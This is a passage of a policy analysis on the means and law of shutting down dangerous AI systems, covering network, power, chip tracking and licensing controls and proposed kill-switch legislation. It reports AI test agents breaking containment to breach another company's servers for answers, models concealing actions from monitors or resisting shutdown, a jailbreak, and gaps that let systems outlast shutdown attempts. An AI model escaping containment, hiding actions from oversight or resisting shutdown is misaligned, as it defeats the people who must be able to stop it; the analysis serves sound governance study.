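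Cutting network links stops the AI system from acting on anything outside, while leaving the machines running and the evidence in place for investigators. Control of the links lies with transit providers, which carry traffic between networks; internet exchanges, where networks connect; and colocation operators. Colgan and colleagues point out that a single missed path defeats the measure, and that blocking every path requires action by many private companies. They consider the legal powers to compel those companies ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

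Blocking a single network address is easy to impose and reverse, but it does little if users can reach the system through another address. A broader block disconnects every customer who relies on the same network links. A government could in principle have network operators cut a foreign country off from an AI provider, but ordering the provider to block that country's accounts would be simpler.

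### Electricity

Many discussions of runaway AI treat cutting the power as the last resort. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut it fast enough.

Cutting off a data centre's grid power may not shut down the AI system it runs, because data centres have backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a power line failure outside Washington that led data centres to switch to backup, removing 3.1 gigawatts of demand from the grid in about 30 seconds. The computers kept running, but lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, so a deliberate cut of that size could also disrupt other people's electricity.

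The other obstacle is legal. PJM Interconnection, the biggest grid operator in the United States, proposed in August 2026 that data centres should have to use their backup generators when supply runs dangerously low. PJM said it did not currently have the authority to curtail power to those sites, according to a Reuters report carried by Slashdot. Even the proposed emergency procedure was designed to keep the data centres running.

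Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, with no developer able to stop the software. If private firms won't act in that case, they think a government would realistically have to go through the courts, with a power cut as a weak backstop at best. In a civilisational emergency, by contrast, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

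Cutting power to a data centre has little effect abroad. An American utility can't disconnect a data centre in Malaysia, and cutting power to one in the United States affects only those foreigners who use services hosted there. The provider may be able to serve them from elsewhere.

### Tracking chips abroad

Chips differ from the other points of control because a control built into a chip could work abroad, in a data centre that a foreign customer owns outright, even if no American company runs the model or hosts the machines.

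The current effort to track AI chips began with smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The Commerce Department cannot inspect every machine abroad, so legislators want to know where the chips are.

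The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips as possible methods. Signals are the hardest to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest as well, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

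The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the round trip covered at most 200t kilometres, so the chip is no more than 100t kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from it and can't be in mainland China. Network congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The distance limit holds as long as the chip's secret key stays inside it.

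Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has located an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, to within 500 kilometres by timing messages to Google's data centres. That is usually accurate enough to tell which region a chip is in, but not always which country.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 was fairly loose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reveal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic audits could be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. An amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June covers reports of diverted chips, including evidence of tampering with the mechanism.

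None of this would let anyone turn a chip off. According to *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the March version bars the mechanisms from affecting how the chips work. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that a section of the Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The center regards that as a kill switch.

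The Act is close to becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that this route inhibits debate on the proposal.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has become much more willing to accept tracking, and the technical objection to it is now hard to take seriously. In March 2026 Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas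 cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which locates chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Two proposals from 2024 went further than tracking. Sastry and others, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described chips with a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically. A chip whose licence had expired would stop or slow down. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license". According to Axios, CNAS thought existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

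The licence can be a short file containing the chip's serial number and either an expiry date or an allowance of computing work. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and a protected part of the chip checks the signature before letting the rest of the chip run at full speed. In an offline design, the customer loads a new file periodically, so the chip needs no constant connection to the issuer. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends offline licensing for enforcing limits on who may use a chip and where, but warns that some mechanisms of this general kind may take years of research to build securely.

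Such a licence would be more useful in an emergency if it lasted a short time. If licences last 30 days, a government that discovers a runaway system the day after a renewal can refuse the next one, but the chips will keep working for another 29 days. If they last an hour, a refusal takes effect within the hour. But every customer then depends on the issuer hour by hour, and a fault at the issuer could stop hospitals and banks on several continents.

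Thirty days is fast enough to put pressure on a country. The expiry date is even an advantage, since the customer can see it coming and has time to give in. The government only has to withhold a file, without sending a command to anything.

The issuer of such a licence also can't tell from it what a chip is doing. The issuer may know who bought the chip and where it is supposed to be, but the same chip can host a runaway agent and, hours later, a hospital's scheduling system. Somebody would still need to trace the dangerous system to particular chips, and could then usually ask the data centre operator to disconnect them.

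Later proposals have mostly been about enforcing export rules. Kellerman discusses a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want a chip to deactivate itself or limit its functions if it moves to an unauthorised area. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences for running advanced chips, and Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This lends some support to critics quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), who said that location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip. It doesn't show that tracking must lead to such controls, and the March version's rule against affecting a chip's functions was a real limit.

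### Nvidia's objection, China's suspicion and the risk of hijacking

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its products had no backdoors, which are hidden ways around a product's security, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The company was responding to both the United States and China. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had confirmed to Bloomberg that the United States was discussing changes to chips for better location tracking. China's cybersecurity agency had questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors that could give the United States access, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

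Nvidia's objection was partly commercial, since a Chinese customer has little reason to buy a chip that Washington can disable, but the security argument is sound. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the same chips go to American and allied customers, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could locate sensitive government and military chips. A disabling function would be worse, because whoever hijacked it could shut down thousands of harmless systems, including those in health care or critical infrastructure.

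The Decoder also cites a Reuters report in which software experts said that a chip's location can be verified without compromising its security. This reasonably addresses concerns about tracking, since a stolen location record is embarrassing and sometimes dangerous but doesn't stop the chips from working. It doesn't address remote disabling, where the harm comes from the wrong person using the function as designed.

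Kellerman argues that even a perfectly engineered system would raise a political problem. If only American officials, or American companies acting under their authority, can disable the world's best chips, the United States gains a great deal of power even if it never disables one. Kellerman draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which has no secret American kill switch, despite rumours. Allied air forces that fly it still depend on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that flow through the United States. AI chips also need drivers and repairs, so their buyers probably have a milder form of that dependence already. A licence would make it much quicker to exploit. Joint control of the licence by several countries might partly address the objection.

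### Published weights and foreign hardware

Most of these controls depend on a provider standing between the user and the model. An open-weight model may not have one. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July, there was no account to close and no developer's server to stop.

The remaining controls are physical, and each requires officials to find the machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, which are easier to locate than a laptop. But there may be thousands of operators in dozens of countries, and a government's order binds only those within its legal reach.

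American chip controls would reach some of that foreign hardware, but not all. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, by Aqib Zakaria, gives rough figures for October 2026 in H100 equivalents. China has around a million units of Chinese-designed chips at home and can use almost another million units remotely, in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The United States has more than thirty million. Nvidia could use a licence it administered to switch off its chips in Malaysia, if they were built for it. The licence would not affect Chinese-designed chips in China or chips already installed, which lack the licensing hardware.

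China's million units are few compared with the American total, but running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A country with a modest stock of its own chips and a set of published weights can keep a model running through almost any foreign shutdown order. This protects its hospitals if a foreign government threatens a shutdown to win a concession. It also means that foreign governments can't switch those copies off if the model turns out to be dangerous.

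### What each control can single out

Stopping a runaway system requires a control that can target machines by what they are doing, while coercing a country requires one that can target them by owner or location. Halting a single job can stop a runaway system but is nearly useless for coercion, so a government that only wants to protect the public would lose little by using only such halts wherever they work. Account controls serve both purposes equally well. A provider takes the same technical step whether it closes an account because an agent is using it to attack hospitals or because the customer is Canadian.

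Whole-model shutdowns, building closures and power cuts target neither dangerous behaviour nor particular customers. They harm bystanders at home, which at least makes them awkward to use as a threat. Chip licences are the most worrying case because they identify owners and locations but not dangerous behaviour, so they would mainly cut off customers. They could still help against a runaway system if its hardware was known, its operator refused to act and the licence was about to expire.

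| Point of control | Against a runaway system | Against a foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | Fast and narrow, once someone has traced the activity | Strong: the provider can block one country and serve the rest |
| One job on a hosted model | Fast and very narrow: 35 seconds on OpenAI's research servers | Almost none: it stops a task, whoever the customer is |
| A whole hosted model | Fast, but only for copies the provider runs; every user loses the model | Blunt: customers at home lose the model too |
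| Data centre | Good if the operator is known and willing; other tenants may lose service | Weak: the provider can often move the work |
| Network links | Can contain a system on known machines if every path closes | Possible, but blocking accounts is simpler |
| Electricity | Unreliable: backup power keeps machines running, and the legal route is slow | Very weak: it does not reach foreign data centres |
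| Chip location tracking | Cannot stop anything; may help to find the machines | Indirect: shows which buyers to refuse next time |
| Renewable chip licence | Slow unless licences are very short; cannot tell dangerous work from harmless | Very strong: reaches machines that foreign customers own, on their own soil |

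## What must be shown before a shutdown is ordered

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could take a model offline but had no published rule about when to do so. Four months later, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still "dangerously unclear" when a kill switch is justified. Two proposals in Washington would define this in law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act after certain things have gone wrong, while a draft bill from Anthropic would let it act only when a very large disaster is close.

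### Three triggers

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
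- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. Unintended conduct is the only one of the four categories with a minimum level of harm. No category covers incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave in a controlled setting) or "other structured testing".

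The phrase "credible risk" also appears in the bill, but only in a passage about the technical means companies might have to maintain, such as a way to slow a model down or move its work to an earlier version. The law could therefore require a company to build the means to respond to a credible risk, but the Secretary could order the company to use them only after an incident.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people (Business Today, *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The figures come from California, where the Assembly Privacy and Consumer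 Protection Committee (2025) used nearly the same ones to describe the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, a law on frontier developers.

Export law has no such numbers. Commerce has not published what makes a model's risk "unacceptable", the word used in the regulation behind the June letter. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) points out that the dispute ended without a public standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government, because the two sides settled it through private letters.

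### Three cases

| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 jailbreak | No, unless officials stretch "loss of control" | No, on the published evidence | Yes: Commerce issued the order |
| Hugging Face breach | Depends on whether it counts as testing | No shutdown, but a duty to report | No threshold to meet, but a licence rule would not stop an internal test |
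| Help with a pathogen, nobody harmed yet | Probably not, until people have died | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Yes, though formally only against foreign users |

No published account describes any damage from the June jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers found by testing the model. On a natural reading, the Kill Switch Act would not have allowed a shutdown order. An official who wanted one could still try to invoke the loss-of-control clause, because a jailbroken model is doing something its developer did not intend. The clause requires no minimum level of harm, and its list of examples is not exhaustive. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if the clause covered them, the Secretary would have grounds to act against almost any company at almost any time. The better reading is that the clause does not cover jailbreaks, because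 a jailbroken model is following a user's instructions and has no goal of its own, but the bill's wording doesn't settle the point.

Under Anthropic's draft, which covers cyberattacks, Commerce would have had to show an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage. It would have struggled to do so because weaker models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Under export law, Commerce had no threshold to meet. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim".

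The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because it began inside a test. The Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled by the time its agents reached another company's servers. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking the test, since they broke in to look for the answers. The exemption is useful because developers provoke models into misbehaving to learn from it, and they would do this less if every success counted as an incident. Limiting the exemption to conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment would protect this work without exempting the breach. If the breach does count as an incident, the loss-of-control clause probably covers it, because nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack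 Hugging Face.

Under Anthropic's draft, the breach would almost certainly not have justified a shutdown. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to Cimino's statement, therefore goes too far when he complains that the breach "would not trigger anything", including a report.

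Export controls would have done little against the breach. A licence requirement governs transfers to foreigners, and OpenAI was running the models on its own servers for its own purposes. A letter like the June one could have barred foreign employees from the work and foreign customers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test would still have continued.

For the last case, suppose government testers find that a public hosted model gives a moderately skilled biologist useful help in making a dangerous pathogen. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it that way yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists this kind of danger among the reasons the government should have the power to block models. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, no incident has occurred. A pathogen can spread for weeks before doctors suspect that it came from a laboratory, let alone that a chatbot helped. Even after ten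 deaths, the Secretary would have to find that the model's conduct caused them, when the obvious cause is the person who released the pathogen.

Anthropic's draft lists biological weapons, and a serious outbreak would easily exceed its harm threshold. People would argue about whether a danger can be imminent when nobody knows of a plot. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), largely avoids this problem. It has a similar harm threshold, but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Under these definitions, the risk has to exist now, but the attack could be months away.

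Commerce could send an export letter the same afternoon, but the letter would formally leave every American user with access, including any who wanted to make the pathogen.

### Weighing the danger against the outage

These triggers set conditions for an order, but meeting them doesn't make an order worthwhile. A simple test is to order a shutdown only if

p × H × r > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, r is the share of that harm a shutdown would avert, and C is the cost of the outage to everyone who loses the service.

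Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an attack would do $10 billion of harm, a shutdown would avert half of it, and the outage would cost $200 million. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the shutdown's expected benefit is p times $5 billion. That equals the cost of the outage when p is 4%, so the government should order the shutdown if p is higher. This threshold is low enough that shutdowns could be justified even if nine in ten were ordered against dangers that turned out not to be real.

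The value of r depends heavily on what else attackers can use. If they can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, a shutdown might avert only 2% of the harm. With the same H and C, the benefit would then not exceed the cost even if the danger were certain. This is why Maldonado proposes that the government first show that the capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. The same reasoning was Anthropic's main argument in June.

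Officials also need to compare a shutdown with the next narrower measure. Suppose that closing the attackers' accounts would avert 40% of the harm and cost $1 million. A full shutdown would then avert only another 10%, or $1 billion, and cost another $199 million. To justify that extra cost, p must be at least about 20%. The 4% threshold applies only when the alternative is to do nothing.

Fixed legal thresholds fit this rule badly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below the draft's threshold. Yet preventing an even chance of that loss is worth $450 million, more than twice the cost of the outage in the example. The Kill Switch Act's clause on deaths and damage has the opposite fault, because a shutdown cannot avert harm that has already happened. The past incident matters as evidence that p is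 high for the next one. The FRONTIER Act weighs the probability and magnitude of a model's risks against those of its benefits, but it applies that test to outside evaluators' assessments, not to emergency orders.

### Costs that fall abroad

A government answers to its own voters and companies, so it may count only the costs that fall on them. In the example, suppose 80% of the outage's cost falls on foreign users and officials ignore that share. They then count only $40 million, and the bar for a shutdown drops from 4% to 0.8%.

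Now let p be 2%. The shutdown would avert an expected $100 million in harm but cost the world $200 million, so it should not happen. Only $40 million of that cost falls on the home country, so the shutdown looks worthwhile to officials there. They are sincere and aren't demanding anything from anyone, but they shut the model down too readily because people abroad bear most of the cost of their mistakes. They also have a political reason to do so, since a minister who allowed an attack will probably be blamed more than one who caused an unnecessary outage.

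Ignoring foreign harm can have the opposite effect and raise the bar. If 80% of the harm would also fall abroad and officials ignore it too, the bar returns to 4%. If most of the harm would fall abroad while the outage hurts mainly domestic customers, the bar rises to 20%, and the government acts too late to protect foreigners. A shutdown power becomes too easy to use when the foreign share of the cost is larger than the foreign share of the harm averted. That is plausible when a model has customers worldwide and the threat is mainly to American networks.

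Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order may have been a misguided or disproportionate response to a real concern rather than a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. No published account shows American officials weighing what those users would lose.

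The Kill Switch Act would require an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but this does not require the Secretary to add up the harm the outage would cause. Anthropic's draft does better, perhaps unintentionally. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a clause requiring the court to consider the harm an order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public", and the quoted words do not limit users to Americans.

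### Who supplies the evidence

Much of the uncertainty about p comes from the state of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyber and biological weapons. Officials therefore depend on whoever brings them the evidence.

The developer usually has the most evidence and the strongest reason to play it down. The Kill Switch Act would require it to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI began stopping its test runs within ten days of the July breach, so a report sent on the last permitted day would have come after the incident was over. The Secretary could act sooner on other evidence, and could issue subpoenas, but would need to know what to investigate. California's SB 53 has the same 15-day limit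 but shortens it to 24 hours when an incident presents an imminent threat, an exception the federal bill lacks.

A report on the warning signs one OpenAI team saw in late May would have been more valuable. If those signs were a covered incident, the report was due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. The exemption for "structured testing" may not have applied, because the behaviour had begun in training runs, which are not obviously testing of that kind. But OpenAI would have reported the signs only if the team that saw them had recognised them as an incident.

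Anthropic's draft relies on outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the 72 hours start when the assessment is completed. If an evaluator discovered in the first week of a six-week assessment that a model could help with a pathogen, they might have no duty to report it for another five weeks.

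The developer could choose and pay the evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim says evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require evaluators to hold a government licence and show that they were independent of the industry. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

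In June the evidence came from another company, although CEPA, a think tank, notes that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Company complaints deserve attention because companies that use a model heavily will find faults that government testers missed. But some of these companies sell competing products, so the government should reproduce the finding itself and run the same requests through rival models. Anthropic did this after the order, but the government could do it before ordering a shutdown, or within days afterward if waiting would be unsafe.

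Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The first two mainly affect H and r in the decision rule, and the other two mainly affect p. The June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's own tests are right, and fairly high on ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. Anthropic drafted the scheme with partners, including Amazon, immediately after a dispute in which a low score on the first criterion was its best defence. The criteria are still sensible, and a government could do the scoring.

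### Classified findings

Officials sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret. People can use a published jailbreak to bypass a model's safeguards until someone fixes the flaw, and details of how a model helps with a pathogen may stay dangerous for years. But secrecy makes a pretext hard to detect. When the June order arrived, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that shortly before the order, administration officials had reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of models.

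Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to tell Congress the determination that prompted an order, but the bill sets no deadline for this and does not require publication. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring a written finding, with its factual basis, for a final order. It would also require a technical assessment if the department had published methods for making one. The department would publish the order and could redact it to protect security or trade secrets, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. Committees of Congress would receive the finding in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary.

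In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without the technical assessment. This is consistent with the decision rule, because a short outage does less harm than a long one and needs less evidence to justify it.

A foreign government would see only the redacted public version of a shutdown order, but it could still learn a good deal if officials left in the estimated harm and whether weaker models had produced the same result. These facts would not help an attacker much, and a government using a fault as a pretext for a shutdown would have to falsify or omit them.

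### The case against both sets of thresholds

Critics of Anthropic's draft think it sets the bar for a shutdown far too high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Commerce would also have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He adds that the court must weigh the harm of blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving it running. His second complaint is a little unfair, since Commerce would have to prove the harm of leaving the model running before the court weighed the harm of blocking it.

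Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters could never be undone. The decision rule partly supports him, since raising H from $10 billion to $10 trillion lowers the required probability from 4% to 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. But no test of a model can distinguish a probability that small from zero. At that level the decision depends on who chooses H, and an official looking for a pretext could justify a shutdown just by describing a large enough catastrophe.

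Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be protected against abuse, though he concedes that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Bullock thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but sees a reason to limit emergency powers for people who don't trust the executive branch, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino has said only that it is probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

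The Kill Switch Act requires too much proof of harm, and its other grounds for a shutdown are too broad. The clauses on concealment and loss of control could cover trivial events. For example, an agent assigned to free disk space might delete a log that the monitoring system reads. It would arguably have concealed an action, and the Secretary could issue an order although nobody was harmed. Serious concealment might go unnoticed, and FindLaw asks how anyone would know if models became very good at it. Better drafting may not come quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

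The bill's supporters have a good reason for not setting a damage threshold, since a system that resists a shutdown is the clearest case for acting before anyone dies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But a law can cover incidents that have done no harm yet and still require them to be serious. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A similar condition in the Kill Switch Act would exclude the deleted log but still cover the resisted shutdown.

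Anthropic's high threshold might also restrain the government less than its critics and defenders assume. According to press accounts, the draft would bar every other agency from halting a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. If he is right, officials unable to show a billion-dollar danger could still send another letter like the one in June.

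## Who gives the order, and who can overturn it

Klaassen and Frazier write that lawmakers have left unclear, among other things, who should decide whether a trigger has been met. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. A Senate bill would leave the decision to the company that built the model.

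### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the sponsor's draft of the Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but neither could veto the order.

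The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable". It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Officials would then verify the company's compliance, inspecting its premises if necessary.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary, who made the original decision, has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, and nothing in the draft requires it to wait for the Secretary's answer. The court has no deadline for ruling.

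The draft sets no expiry date for an order, and the 60-day limit makes that omission more serious. If the company repairs the fault on day 70, the Secretary could keep the order in force to win an unrelated concession. By then both of the company's deadlines would have passed, and the draft has no procedure for arguing that the original reason no longer applies. The company could try suing under general administrative law, but the review provided by the Act covers only how an order began, so it might not cover an order that became coercive later.

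The draft requires the company to notify users but gives them no right of appeal. They might not be able to challenge the order under general administrative law either. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let milk consumers challenge federal milk-price orders, because Congress had let milk handlers seek review but had not provided a way for consumers to do so. A government lawyer could make the same argument against a hospital that lost its software, and a foreign hospital would be in an even weaker position.

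Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The department would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either fine. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about a seventh of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion, which could find paying the fine cheaper than shutting down. The Attorney General is probably the stronger threat to a large company, because he or she could ask a court to enforce the order even before a violation occurred.

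### Whom the Secretary could order

The Act covers fewer companies than its sponsors suggest. A "covered entity" must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offer it to outside users, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this definition would have excluded the models involved in the June order and the Hugging Face breach, although Ted Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model involved in the breach.

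Officials could reply that "technology" means a company's whole family of models. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and could use those updates to close the gap. But a dispute over whether the law applies to a three-day-old model could still arise during an emergency, when there is little time to settle it.

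Smaller operators would be harder to include. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that loses control of a licensed model it adapted for commercial hacking work. That firm probably earns too little to be a covered entity. The Secretary could send an order to the developer that licensed the weights, but the firm's agent would keep running.

### Commerce, a judge or the company

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. The Secretary could issue a provisional order first, followed by a final one with written findings.

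The bill also gives the decision-maker regular information, which the Kill Switch Act mostly lacks. The Secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, developers would have to report a critical safety incident to that official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. The assessors would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for reporting failures, and state attorneys general who signed up to receive the incident reports could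 also sue over those failures.

Anthropic's draft also starts with Commerce, but the department could not issue the order itself and would have to take its evidence to a federal judge. The draft would reportedly bar any other agency from acting, which would matter a great deal to a company that has had trouble with several departments in one year. But if, as Anthropic says, the bar does not cover export controls, officials could still choose a weaker procedure.

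Senate negotiators have considered a role for federal courts too, when the government wants to block a release. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They also discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and letting government auditors test models. Companies would be able to challenge a decision in court. The negotiators had not settled how much the government could do by itself.

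Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would keep the government out of the decision to use a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build one in, and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that companies would be responsible for using it. The requirement would presumably also apply to foreign developers with American customers, since it depends on where a developer sells.

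### A judge before the order or after it

Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown can prevent a mistaken one, but the danger continues during the hearing. If a judge instead reviews the shutdown afterwards, there is no delay, but users of a harmless model lose access to it until the court rules.

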